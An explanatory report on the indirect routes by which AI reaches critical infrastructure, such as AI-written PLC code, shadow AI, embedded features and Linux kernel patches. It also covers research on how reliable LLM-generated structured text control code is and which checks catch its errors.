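# How AI reaches critical infrastructure without being formally deployed there

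## How can AI reach critical infrastructure if nobody deployed it there?

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or national security, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. Governments define its exact scope in law. A 2001 US statute, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, covers physical and virtual systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on the country. American officials sort these systems into 16 sectors, from dams to financial services.

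Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. All 16 critical infrastructure sectors contain some, according to the standard US government handbook on the subject, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). An office can restart a frozen server with little disruption, but a water works that restarts a controller at the wrong moment may cut off a town's water. OT typically stays in place for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment.

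AI can enter critical infrastructure without an operator deciding to install it, through a piece of software, a report or an employee's question to a chatbot. Much of the recent concern is about large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots and coding assistants and produce text or computer code in response to written requests.

### One pump, from the sensor to the office

In this invented example, a water works supplies a small hill town. A booster pump draws water from a main in the valley and pushes it up to a storage tank above the houses. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The PLC starts the pump's motor when the level falls below a lower set point and stops it when the level reaches an upper one.

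Engineers call this a control loop. A sensor measures, a controller compares the measurement with a target, an actuator (here the motor) changes something physical, and the sensor measures again. The Washington State Department of Health's *Pump Controls* shows much the same arrangement for a well pump, with alarms for high and low water and a switch that lets staff choose manual or automatic operation.

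The loop runs without anyone watching, but operators can monitor it through a human-machine interface, a screen that displays the tank level and lets them change the set points. A utility with several sites usually links them through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which polls each site every, say, 5 or 60 seconds, raises alarms and sends out new set points. A database called a historian stores the readings. Some of them go to the office network, where managers use them to plan maintenance and write reports.

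The Purdue model sorts these computers into levels by how close they are to the physical process. *Protect* (2024), a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fact sheet for water utilities, assigns Levels 0 to 3 to OT and Levels 4 and 5 to office computing. A utility can place a buffer network between Levels 3 and 4, with firewalls that filter and log the traffic. The table below shows where the pump fits in this scheme. Its last column draws on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

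| Purdue level | At the water works | Examples of AI use from CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pressure sensor, pump motor | Readings that can train a model |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Operator's screen, SCADA system | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
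| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers, email, reports | LLMs that assist with business processes, analysis of exported OT data |

LLMs, on this account, typically run at Levels 4 and 5, well away from the pump, but their output can still affect it. An operator can read a chatbot's answer in the office and then type a new set point into the control-room screen, and no firewall filters that step. EPA considers it virtually impossible, even at the most secure facilities, to maintain a true air gap, meaning no connection between OT and office networks. It cites Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that could spread on removable media.

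The pump also needs a device that protects the pressure in the valley main. If that pressure is already low, a pump that keeps drawing can pull it below zero, and dirty groundwater can then enter through leaks. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Pumps and controls* requires booster pumps to have an automatic cutoff or a regulating valve that keeps the pressure on the intake side from dropping below 10 pounds per square inch. It also requires controls that shut a pump off when cavitation is likely (vapour bubbles form and collapse inside the pump, which damages it). The low-pressure cutoff is a safety function, an action that keeps equipment in a safe state or returns it to one.

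Safety functions act at the bottom of the Purdue model, close to the equipment, but they are not always separate from the ordinary controls. Chemical plants and refineries often have a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in normal control does not disable it. Designers once isolated such systems completely, but Stouffer and colleagues note that some modern products combine control and safety and let the two communicate. A small water works also has to choose whether to keep them separate. A pressure switch wired directly into the motor's circuit stops the pump whatever the PLC's program contains. If the cutoff is a few lines in the program that also controls the tank level, one bad edit can break both the cutoff and the level control.

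In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent components fail for the same reason. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2024), warns that design defects missed by verification and testing can cause such failures. Virginia requires booster stations to have at least two pumping units, which helps when a motor burns out but not when both pumps depend on the same faulty routine. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of AI security in infrastructure, that a compromised model, dataset or cloud service can also create a shared risk for otherwise unconnected organisations.

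### Formal deployment, and four ways around it

If the water works decided to buy a model that predicts pump failures, that would be a formal deployment, meaning an operator's deliberate, approved and documented introduction of an AI system for a stated use. Under CISA's guidance, staff begin with a business case, in which they consider whether a simpler, established technology would do and state what the new system has to achieve. In the guidance's fictional example, a model for an industrial generator must detect potential failures 30 days in advance and reduce downtime by 25%. Senior managers, control engineers and cybersecurity staff all take part in the decision. Engineers then test the model, first on equipment set aside for testing, then on more realistic hardware, and only after that in the working plant. The operator also keeps an inventory of its AI components and logs their inputs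 and outputs.

Vendors and operators are supposed to test software updates to operational technology thoroughly before installing them, and owners have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. So AI that arrives without a formal deployment may still go through the same tests as any other change, but nobody asks or records whether AI was involved.

There are four main indirect routes, and the hill town's water works could meet all of them in a single year.

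AI-written code is perhaps the easiest route to overlook. The works hires a contractor to make its two pumps alternate so that they wear evenly. The contractor's programmer asks a coding assistant for the routine, reads it through and loads it into the PLC with the rest of the job. No model runs at the works afterwards, and the program that remains may look no different from one a person wrote.

Staff can also bring AI in by asking it for advice. Suppose an operator finds an unfamiliar fault code on a pump's motor drive, asks a chatbot on her phone about it, gets a plausible explanation and changes a setting. The site's log records the change and her name, but not the chatbot. This is an example of shadow AI, which is staff use of AI outside the organisation's approval and controls. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), an interview study by Australia's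 national science agency, also applies the term to unassessed AI features inside approved products. Those features are easier to discuss separately, because an employee who uses one may have broken no rule and may not know it is there.

AI-generated analysis reaches the pump more slowly, through a human decision. For example, a consultant uses a language model to condense ten years of demand records into a report. The summary understates the summer peak, and the board, which reads only the summary, postpones buying a third pump without anyone having touched the OT. The error becomes apparent three years later, in a hot July, when the two existing pumps cannot keep the tank full.

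AI can also arrive as embedded AI, meaning a model built into a product that the buyer wanted for another purpose. For example, the supplier of the works' SCADA software might issue an update that adds a model to rank alarms and hide the ones it scores as unimportant. The works bought the software to watch its pumps, but the model could now hide a low-pressure alarm from the operator. CISA warns that some OT devices already come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to function. This route is older than chatbots. According to a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, infrastructure providers have long relied on commercial security products that use AI to detect malicious activity.

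### Contact, exposure and harm

Accounts of AI in infrastructure often fail to distinguish between contact, exposure and harm. Contact means only that a model or its output has reached the organisation somewhere. If a clerk at the water works uses a chatbot to polish the staff newsletter, that is contact, but it doesn't make the pump any less safe. Exposure means that a model or its output could affect a critical function. The alternation routine creates exposure as soon as it starts running, even if every line of it is correct. Harm means that something actually goes wrong, such as both pumps stopping, the tank emptying and the town losing its water.

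An exposure may never cause harm. The contractor's tests might catch a faulty routine, or the operator might notice the falling tank level and switch to manual control. Security specialists also use "exposure" for leaked data, as when an employee pastes engineering drawings into a public chatbot. An attacker could use those drawings, but the leak does not itself bring AI output into a pump's controls.

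International definitions draw a similar line between possible and actual damage. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harms it lists include disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss. The word "indirectly" extends the definition of an incident to harm that comes through the contractor's code or the consultant's report. Exposure is a broader notion than hazard. Sound, well-tested code that controls a pump exposes a critical function, but showing that harm is plausible requires further argument.

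Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian organisations in communications, energy and water between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one organisation reported no shadow AI, meaning AI used without formal approval. Nobody described informal use in a safety-critical role, and the researchers found no major incidents. The interviews are good evidence that informal use is common in these organisations, but much weaker evidence that it rarely reaches safety-critical roles, because most interviewees were executives and managers and the researchers accept that they may have missed practices on the front line.

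### Who knows about it

"Unrecorded" can mean several things, and whether anyone could still find out where the code came from depends on which one applies. In the extreme case, nobody knows. The programmer who accepted the coding assistant's suggestion made no note of it and has since changed jobs, and the contractor never asked. Auditors at the water works could check every document on file without finding out where the routine came from.

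In other cases the vendor knows the product contains AI but the operator does not. The supplier of the alarm-ranking feature, for example, has engineers who built it and perhaps release notes that mention it. One of the Australian interviewees complained that references to AI in product updates may be "embedded in small text", and another that vendors change the underlying model whenever they like. Since the vendor has this information, an operator could demand it in a contract.

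In other cases, people on site know that AI is being used, but that knowledge doesn't spread beyond them. The night operator's colleagues may all use the same chatbot. At one Australian organisation, software meant to stop sensitive data from leaving was triggered more than 1,300 times in a month. AI use can therefore leave plenty of traces inside a company and still be missing from every official count of AI adoption, because those counts depend on who is asked and what they are asked.

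People who accept that all this contact exists still disagree about whether unrecorded AI makes a critical function more likely to fail, or mainly leaves operators knowing less about systems that are roughly as safe as before. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues see "assurance erosion", in which small, undocumented uses gradually become normal and operators can no longer show how their systems and decisions came about. Several of their interviewees, however, thought the incidents they had seen were benign. A control engineer might add that a hard-wired pressure switch stops the pump regardless of who or what wrote the program.

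## How does AI-written code get into control software, and how much of it is there?

An AI model can write code for any of the software that runs a pump, and the program in the PLC is only part of that software. The PLC also has firmware, the built-in software that lets it start up, read its inputs and run the program an engineer loads. The operator's screen probably runs on an ordinary operating system such as Windows or Linux, and small scripts copy readings from the control room to the office.

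### The program in the PLC

The programmer who writes the hill town's pump-alternation routine works on a laptop, using software from the PLC's manufacturer. Such software typically offers several programming languages, including ladder diagram, which looks like an electrical wiring drawing, and structured text, which a chatbot can write easily because it looks like ordinary computer code. She describes the job to a chatbot and gets back thirty lines of structured text. She renames the variables to match the real inputs and outputs, tries the routine in a simulator and loads it into the PLC.

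At that point she may be the only person who knows she used AI, and the best record of it is the conversation in her chatbot account. The water works receives a project file, some drawings and a test sheet, which normally have no place to record the tools she used. If another contractor edits the routine two years later, it will mix lines from her, the chatbot and the second contractor, and even she might struggle to tell them apart.

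A plant with its own control engineer can do without a contractor, which keeps knowledge of the control software on site until that engineer leaves.

### Firmware, and the people who write it

At a device manufacturer, a developer working on firmware accepts a suggestion from a coding assistant, a colleague reviews the change, and a version-control system stores it under the developer's name. A build server then turns the source code into a binary file, which the device can run but people can't easily read. The developer knows about the AI, and the reviewer and the team's manager may know too. A water works that buys the device gets the binary, a version number and some release notes. It could ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the software's components, but an SBOM usually gives each component's name and version, not how the code was written.

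Testing the finished device from outside is possible but awkward. *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems*, from the University of Waterloo, suggests measuring a device's power consumption to tell whether a test input has triggered a new response.

In 2025, RunSafe Security, an American company that sells protection for embedded software (software built into devices), surveyed more than 200 professionals in the US, the UK and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. Of those surveyed, 80.5% used AI tools in embedded development and 83.5% had deployed AI-generated code to production systems (RunSafe Security, 2025).

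More people had shipped AI-written code than were using AI, which the wording may explain. Someone who used an assistant last year and then stopped has deployed AI-written code but doesn't "currently use" the tools. The same could be true of someone whose supplier delivered the code. In a sample of about 200, the gap is only about six people.

The definition of deployment is a bigger problem. The 83.5% covers people who deployed AI-generated code "either broadly or in limited cases", according to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*. One AI-written function that formats a log file would presumably be enough. Nearly half of the respondents met the stricter test of using such code across multiple systems. Only 19% named code generation as a use of AI, behind testing and validation at 28%. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with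 83.5% unless the question asked for each respondent's main use.

Reports of the survey differ on whether anyone avoids AI altogether. *AI Is Accelerating Embedded Software Development, and Organizations Must Evolve Security Practices* (Landon, 2025) says 2% of respondents don't use it. Help Net Security writes that nobody avoids it entirely, but a few lines later says that a small fraction don't use it.

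The other survey, of 785 people, came from Black Duck, which sells software testing tools. It found that 89% of organisations used AI coding assistants. Respondents' most common programming language was Python, at 27%, just ahead of C++. Python is an unusual choice for code that switches a motor on and off, so many respondents may work on gateways, dashboards or data processing.

In Black Duck's survey, a quarter of the organisations prohibited AI coding assistants, but 75% of those admitted that their developers used them anyway (the survey's lead researcher, in an interview, put it at about 70%). These make up nearly one in five of all the organisations surveyed. If the maker of the hill town's PLC were one of them, it might truthfully tell the water works that its policy forbids AI coding assistants while shipping firmware that contains AI-written code.

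Both companies have a commercial reason to present AI-written code as widespread and risky. RunSafe, for example, sells the runtime protection that its respondents rated "highly important". Even so, two separate surveys produced figures between 80% and 90%, so embedded developers as a group are probably not avoiding AI. But the surveys count people and organisations, so an engineer who used a chatbot for one test script counts as much as a team that generated half its firmware. Neither company measured how much of the AI-written code runs a safety function.

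### Linux, where the developers tried to keep a record

Device makers seldom write all their own software. Many build on Linux, a free operating system whose source code anyone can read. The Civil Infrastructure Platform has spent almost ten years working on a version of Linux for industrial use, according to LWN's *Leading items* (2025).

A change to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, starts as a patch that a developer emails to the maintainer of the relevant part. If the maintainer accepts it, it moves up to Linus Torvalds, who decides what goes into each release. A manufacturer then adapts a release to its hardware and installs it in a product such as an operator's panel. By the time the panel reaches a water works, the patch has passed through several organisations, and the developer who wrote it has probably never heard of the later ones.

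The knowledge that AI wrote a piece of code can be lost at the first step, when a project accepts it. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes a maintainer who accepted a patch and was surprised to learn that an LLM had generated it. Kernel developers discussed the problem at a meeting late that year and agreed that contributors should disclose their tools. The resulting policy came out with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). In the version published in the Linux kernel documentation as *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human may sign off a patch, and that person takes full responsibility for it. Patches written with AI help should carry an "Assisted-by" tag, which stays in the project's history permanently.

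In a July 2026 message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Corbet (2026) reported AI-disclosure tags on 706 changes in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. He didn't take this as the real share, and said in the same message that developers widely ignored the disclosure rule. Christian Brauner, whom he was answering, thought that most people outside the core group didn't disclose. Later that month, Corbet noted in *coding-assistants* (2026) that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* adds that the guidelines exempted trivial uses. The real share is therefore at least 5%, and probably well above it.

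Corbet recalled two reasons for naming the model in the tag. Developers could find the patches an LLM was used for if a court ruled against it over copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He was not sure that either would prove useful. The security reason matters more for a waterworks, because the same flaw could be in many devices from different makers. But Brauner objected that the tags gave AI companies free advertising, and the developers shortened them to "Assisted-by: LLM", which no longer identifies the model.

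In October the maintainers decided to drop the requirement, according to Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), published a day later, still called this a proposal. The maintainers still want to know how a patch came about. They suggest putting the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, according to a passage from the news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Cover letters remain in the mailing-list archive but aren't normally included with the source code, so a panel manufacturer that downloads the kernel would have to look for them separately.

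LPAR, a personal blog, complains that nobody will readily be able to tell whether LLM-generated code introduced a defect. Brauner's side can fairly reply that the tag never made this possible, because most people leave it off. A manufacturer that assumed an untagged patch was human-written would often have been wrong. Still, the 706 tagged changes could at least be found.

AI has taken on more of the Linux kernel's maintenance. Torvalds wrote in August that a large number of fixes was the new normal, many of them prompted by AI review. TNW points out that a person can repair a bug that an AI found, which adds no AI-written code to the kernel. But in November, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that one part of the kernel, the Berkeley Packet Filter, had received more AI fixes than AI bug reports. The kernel's written policy requires an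 AI assistant that finds a bug to write and test a fix as well, and to leave the sending to a human.

Security fixes may be how AI-written Linux code first reaches older plants. OT stays in service so long that a panel from 2019 may still run a kernel that predates coding assistants. That panel will never get new kernel features, but developers adapt important fixes for older kernels, and manufacturers pass some of them on as updates. An operator who installs every update could therefore end up with more AI-written code than one who never updates. This isn't a reason to stop updating, because systems without the fixes remain vulnerable.

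### Scripts between the plant and the office

Suppose the manager of a water works wants the pumps' running hours in a spreadsheet every Monday. An engineer asks a chatbot for a short Python script that reads the historian and writes the file. She checks the first few rows and schedules the script to run weekly, all within an hour. There is no supplier, contract or release note, and the script may not go through the review that a PLC change would get. Often the only sign of it is a file on a server with a name like "hours_new2". The engineer knows where the script came from, but after she leaves, her successor has little reason to ask because it works.

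A script that only reads data can give the manager wrong information, but it can't move a valve. Some scripts also send data to the control system. If the engineer later adds a few lines that load next week's tank levels from the spreadsheet into the SCADA system, a script written for office convenience will be changing the pump's set points, and the works will have gone from contact to exposure without buying anything.

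### Trying to measure the code itself

Researchers can try to recognise AI-written code from its text alone, which avoids relying on people's answers or voluntary tags. The largest attempt, *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), examined changes made from January 2022 to mid-2025 in the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code.

The researchers first built a test set of about 80,000 files. Half came from projects from 2008 to 2010, before LLMs existed, and 11 models wrote the other half. The researchers then combined five existing detectors, all designed for ordinary prose. One detector runs first, and if it is more than 90% confident that a model wrote the file, the file is labeled AI-written. Otherwise, all five detectors score the file, and it gets that label if the weighted average, with the first detector's score counted twice, is 0.53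 or more.

This combination caught 72% of the AI-written files in the test. Its precision was also 72%, and half of the test files were human-written, so it wrongly flagged about 29% of those. Because of these false alarms, the share of files it flags in real projects differs from the share that AI wrote. If AI wrote a fraction *p* of the files, the detector should flag 0.72*p* + 0.29(1 − *p*) of them. Solving for *p* gives the last column below.

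| Files | Share flagged by Wang and colleagues | Share written by AI, if the test error rates held |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 38.6% | 23% |
| Core logic | 34.5% | 13% |
| Tests | 22.3% | below zero |
| Configuration and data | 9.7% | below zero |
| TypeScript (mostly web applications) | 45.4% | 39% |
| C (common in firmware) | 27.3% | below zero |

A share below zero is impossible, so the error rates from the test cannot hold for all real code. The detector flagged only about 4% of files in the ten projects with the lowest rates, so its false-alarm rate there must be far below 29%, though it may be far higher than 29% elsewhere. Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, yet GitHub Copilot, the best-known coding assistant of the time, only went on general sale that June. The corrected column is therefore no better an estimate than the raw one, and mainly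 shows how little can be concluded from the flagged shares.

Wang and colleagues summarize their results as showing that AI concentrates in tests, documentation and connecting code, while core logic remains mostly human-written. Their figures are consistent with the claim about core logic, since the detector left about two thirds of those files unflagged. But it flagged core logic more often than tests, which doesn't fit the claim that AI concentrates in tests. Anyone who cites the study as evidence that AI stays out of core logic is relying on the summary, not the measurements.

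*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) looked only at code whose developers had mentioned AI in a comment, so it did not rely on a detector to identify AI-written code. It classified 35,361 such comments and blocks of code and found that developers mostly used AI to write working code and to explain concepts, which counts against the idea that AI mainly writes tests and documentation. The method misses developers who leave no comment, and they may use AI differently.

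All of this may already be out of date. Wang and colleagues' data stop in mid-2025, and *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) cites industry reports that code changes on GitHub were on course to rise from about 1 billion in 2025 to 14 billion in 2026.

The findings apply only loosely to control software. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers working in C and Java are more cautious because mistakes there have worse consequences. That may well be true, and it would be reassuring for firmware, but a flagged share of 27% isn't evidence for it when the detector's false-alarm rate is 29%. The ten languages listed for the human-written test files include C++ but not C, and none of the languages made for PLCs. Only 166 of the nearly 40,000 AI-written test files fall under "platforms and systems", probably the category closest to device software. A survey of popular GitHub projects would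 also miss PLC programs, which are usually kept on a contractor's laptop and in the plant's own backups.

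## How reliable is AI-written control code, and what catches its errors?

Few PLC programs are public, so researchers usually test AI by giving a model a written task and using a computer to check the program the model writes. The results depend heavily on the programming language and on what the researchers count as success.

### Five languages, and the one researchers test

IEC 61131-3, the international standard for PLC programming, defines five languages. Three are graphical: ladder diagram (also called ladder logic), function block diagram (boxes joined by lines), and sequential function chart (the steps of a process, with conditions for moving from one to the next). The other two, structured text and the little-used instruction list, are text-based.

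Ladder logic, a graphical language for control code, accounts for more than 80% of global use, according to Zhang and de Sousa (2024) in *Exploring LLM Support for Generating IEC 61131-3 Graphic Language Programs*. They explain that it suits technicians who understand circuits but have never learned a language like Python. Researchers mostly test structured text, because LLMs handle text better than drawings. *LLM4SFC* (2025) also notes that little work covers the graphical languages.

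Zhang and de Sousa asked GPT-4 to draw ladder diagrams with keyboard characters. One task was a pair of pumps that take turns emptying a reservoir, much like the hill town's alternation routine, and another was a motor with start and stop buttons. GPT-4 got both wrong, but the model was from early 2024, and circuits are unusually hard to draw with keyboard characters. *Ladder Logic Translation using Large Language Models in Industrial Automation* (Ogundare, 2026) tested an LLM on translating a ladder program from Rockwell's file format to Siemens's. The LLM translated 35 of the 41 branch elements correctly. A branch works like the word "or" by giving the current a second path, so if the translation loses one, a pump may no longer start from its manual switch.

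*Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models*, a comparison from TU Dresden, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Grok V3 on structured text and function block diagrams. The researchers loaded each program into CODESYS, a widely used programming tool, and recorded whether it imported, compiled and worked as intended. The models could write working programs for a wide range of control tasks, particularly in structured text. They made more errors in function block diagrams because the file has to keep many cross-references between boxes consistent. Including worked examples in the prompt, or asking the model to reason step by step, improved the results.

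The success rates below are therefore for structured text, and they probably overstate how well AI performs in plants that run on ladder logic. But many PLCs accept both languages in one project, so a ladder logic plant can still end up with a structured text routine written by a chatbot.

### A pump program that compiles and is wrong

Before a PLC can run a program, the engineer's software has to compile it, or translate it into instructions for the device. The compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but it can't detect valid code that makes a pump do the wrong thing.

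Suppose the specification for a fill pump says that it must stop when the tank reaches 90% and stay off until an operator resets it, so that somebody looks at the tank before the pump runs again. A chatbot might offer this:

```
PumpRun := Level < 90.0;
```

The line compiles. In a simulator, the engineer raises the level from 50% to 95%, and the pump runs and then stops at 90%, as it should. But when the town draws some water and the level falls to 89.9%, the pump starts again even though nobody has pressed the reset button. The program doesn't store the fact that it stopped the pump, and it doesn't include the reset button.

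A corrected version stores the trip:

```
VAR RETAIN
    Tripped : BOOL := FALSE;
END_VAR
VAR
    ResetPress : R_TRIG;
END_VAR

ResetPress(CLK := Reset);
IF Level >= 90.0 THEN
    Tripped := TRUE;
ELSIF ResetPress.Q THEN
    Tripped := FALSE;
END_IF;
PumpRun := NOT Tripped;
```

In each scan, a PLC reads its inputs, runs the program from top to bottom and sets its outputs, usually many times a second. The variable "Tripped" is a latch. It becomes true when the level reaches 90% and stays true in later scans, even after the level falls. RETAIN keeps the value through a power cut. R_TRIG is a standard block that responds only when the button goes from released to pressed, so a button that sticks down can't keep clearing the trip. Pressing reset while the tank is still above 90% has no effect, because the program checks the level first.

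The test that separates the two programs has to let the level fall:

| Step | Level | Reset button | One-line program | Corrected program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | Released | Pump runs | Pump runs |
| 2 | 90% | Released | Pump off | Pump off |
| 3 | 85% | Released | **Pump runs** | **Pump off** |
| 4 | 85% | Pressed | Pump runs | Pump runs |

The two programs behave differently only at step 3. A tester who stopped after step 2, or who looked only at the final state, would pass both.

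### What the experiments measured

Early research mostly measured how many programs compiled. Zhang and de Sousa report that LLM4PLC, a 2024 system that fed errors from automatic checkers back to the model, raised the success rate from 47% to 72%. They worried that the models had memorised the tasks, which came from a standard library.

*AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the manufacturer's functions and some similar solved examples, then returned compiler errors for up to three rounds of repair. On 914 tasks for Siemens and CODESYS software, more than 90% of the programs compiled. Each program took 52 seconds and cost $0.13 on average. Without this help, 58% of the same model's programs compiled on the CODESYS tasks and between 15% and 27% on the Siemens tasks.

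Yang and colleagues then ran some of the compiled programs on 71 tasks with usable tests, and 35 programs passed every test. The researchers take this as support for their system, but it also means that about half of the compiled programs they ran did something wrong.

Ranking models by how often their code compiles can put a worse model ahead of a better one. Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025), in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, built an assistant for Mitsubishi Electric's version of structured text and tested it on 100 requests. GPT-5's code compiled 87% of the time with access to the manuals and 56% without. A much smaller model, which the team had trained to run on an engineer's own computer, reached 86%, compared with 73% for GPT-4.1. But the small model often wrote incoherent logic and applied functions incorrectly, and users preferred GPT-4.1. The small model's code may have compiled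 so often because the team had trained it only on examples that compiled.

*Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* reports near-perfect scores for AI-written structured text code on 25 use cases, but none of the scores came from running the code. They were based on similarity to reference text, evaluations by other LLMs and expert review. The paper left tests of running programs to future work.

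Two studies from October 2026 are more informative because they watch what the program does. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, collected 301 structured text tasks, each with a working reference program that the models never saw. They ran the AI's program and the reference side by side on the same inputs and compared every output after every scan. GPT-5.5, on its first attempt, compiled 97% of the time and matched the reference 84% of the time. Across all eight models the figures were 85% and 75%. Longer programs did much worse:

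| Length of the reference program | Tasks | Compiled | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 lines | 75 | 91% | 87% |
| 21 to 40 lines | 145 | 89% | 80% |
| 41 to 80 lines | 54 | 73% | 55% |
| More than 80 lines | 27 | 73% | 49% |

Matching is a strict standard because even a rounding difference counts as a failure, but a reviewer attributed only three of 157 mismatches to numerical precision. Another 15 came from errors in resets or priorities and 14 from failing to hold a stored value, which are the kinds of mistake in the one-line pump program. Chen and colleagues also found that checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34.

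The other study, *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), connects the program to a simulated machine. The program's outputs move the equipment, and the equipment's new position determines the next sensor readings. One of the study's faulty programs closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises a lift. The commands come in the right order, but if the gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

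GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases, which involve a single function, but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. It also broke safety rules, such as a ban on certain movements, in 65% of the hard motion-control runs and 32% of the hard material-handling runs. The hill town's pump resembles the easy cases, while two pumping stations that draw on the same main would be more like the hard ones.

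These figures will date quickly. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed about 9% of the easy cases and none of the hard ones. Kim and colleagues also gave each model a single attempt without tools or feedback, which is harsher than normal engineering practice. But four systems that added rounds of checking to GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement. The tasks come from factory equipment, and nobody has compared the simulated machines with measurements from real ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often AI-written code would fail at a water works. The results are better evidence of where it fails, which is mostly in coordination and timing.

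### Does it help to tell the model that the code is for critical infrastructure?

*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether models write more secure code when a request mentions critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. It used nine Python tasks, each prone to a particular security weakness. Each task had a neutral version, a version with only the vocabulary changed to suit a sector, and a full request that might come from someone working in that sector. With eight critical sectors, seven models and five repeats, this made 5,355 evaluations.

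Automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts, 13.2% of those from prompts with sector vocabulary and 11.4% of those from full sector requests. The differences are small enough to be chance, and no single sector differed reliably from the neutral prompts. The scanners also flagged 10.5% of the programs from control requests set in online shopping and online education, so any slight effect is not due to the infrastructure being critical.

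Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran conclude that the choice of model matters more than the sector. Among the five models that answered nearly every request, the flagged share ran from 11.6% to 16.1%, a range barely wider than the one between sectors. They base their conclusion on the same models doing badly in every condition.

The percentages depend heavily on the nine tasks. Of 515 flagged programs, 410 came from one task about loading saved data, where the models usually chose a Python function that can run hidden code when it opens a file. The scanners flagged nothing in six of the tasks, but when the researchers read 90 programs from those tasks, they found real weaknesses in 24.

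None of this was PLC code, and water was not among the eight sectors. The result applies most directly to the scripts that carry data between a plant and its office. An engineer who asks a chatbot for such a script can't expect safer code just because she says it is for a water works. She would do better to ask directly for secure code. SecDrift cites earlier research in which explicit instructions reduced vulnerabilities by up to 16%.

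### What each check can miss

A plant's engineers have several chances to catch a bad AI-written program before it does damage, but the one-line pump program shows how one could pass most of these checks.

The first check is **review** by a qualified automation engineer, which Kersting and colleagues say all generated code must have. A reviewer with the specification has a good chance of noticing that the reset button is missing from the one-line program. Reviewers can also use knowledge that no test contains. For example, one engineer who read AutoPLC's output pointed out that a program determined a motor's direction from the state of a button, although the relay behind the button takes time to act.

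Errors in the order of instructions are harder to see. Chen and colleagues describe a GPT-4o program that should have shifted four stored bits by one place. Each of its four assignments looked right, but the program made them in the wrong order, so the new value was copied into all four positions at once. Reviewers also get tired, or come to trust the tool. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer says people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".

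**Simulation** would expose the one-line program if a test let the level fall. But a chatbot that writes both the program and the tests may misread the specification the same way in both, and so leave that test out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their system, which has the model write tests before any code. The tests still helped pick better programs, and together with automatic repair of compiler errors they raised the share that matched the reference from 75% to 83%.

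Automatic checks can accept faulty programs and reject correct ones. *SemaPLC* (2026) describes an AI agent that checks a program against the specification, compiles it and runs it before delivery. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the system with GPT-4o, it accepted 75 programs, of which six were wrong, and rejected 42 that were right. A simulator also includes only the physics built into it. If a real valve takes eight seconds to close but the simulated one takes two, a program that passes the test can still cause a failure at the plant.

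**Formal verification** replaces individual tests with a mathematical search. The engineer states a property, and a tool either proves that the program always satisfies it or produces a sequence of inputs that violates it. This could find a rare combination of inputs that no tester thought of, but the proof covers only the stated property. If the engineer writes "the pump is off whenever the level is 90% or higher", the one-line program satisfies it. To catch the error, she would have to write that the pump, once stopped by a high level, stays off until someone presses reset.

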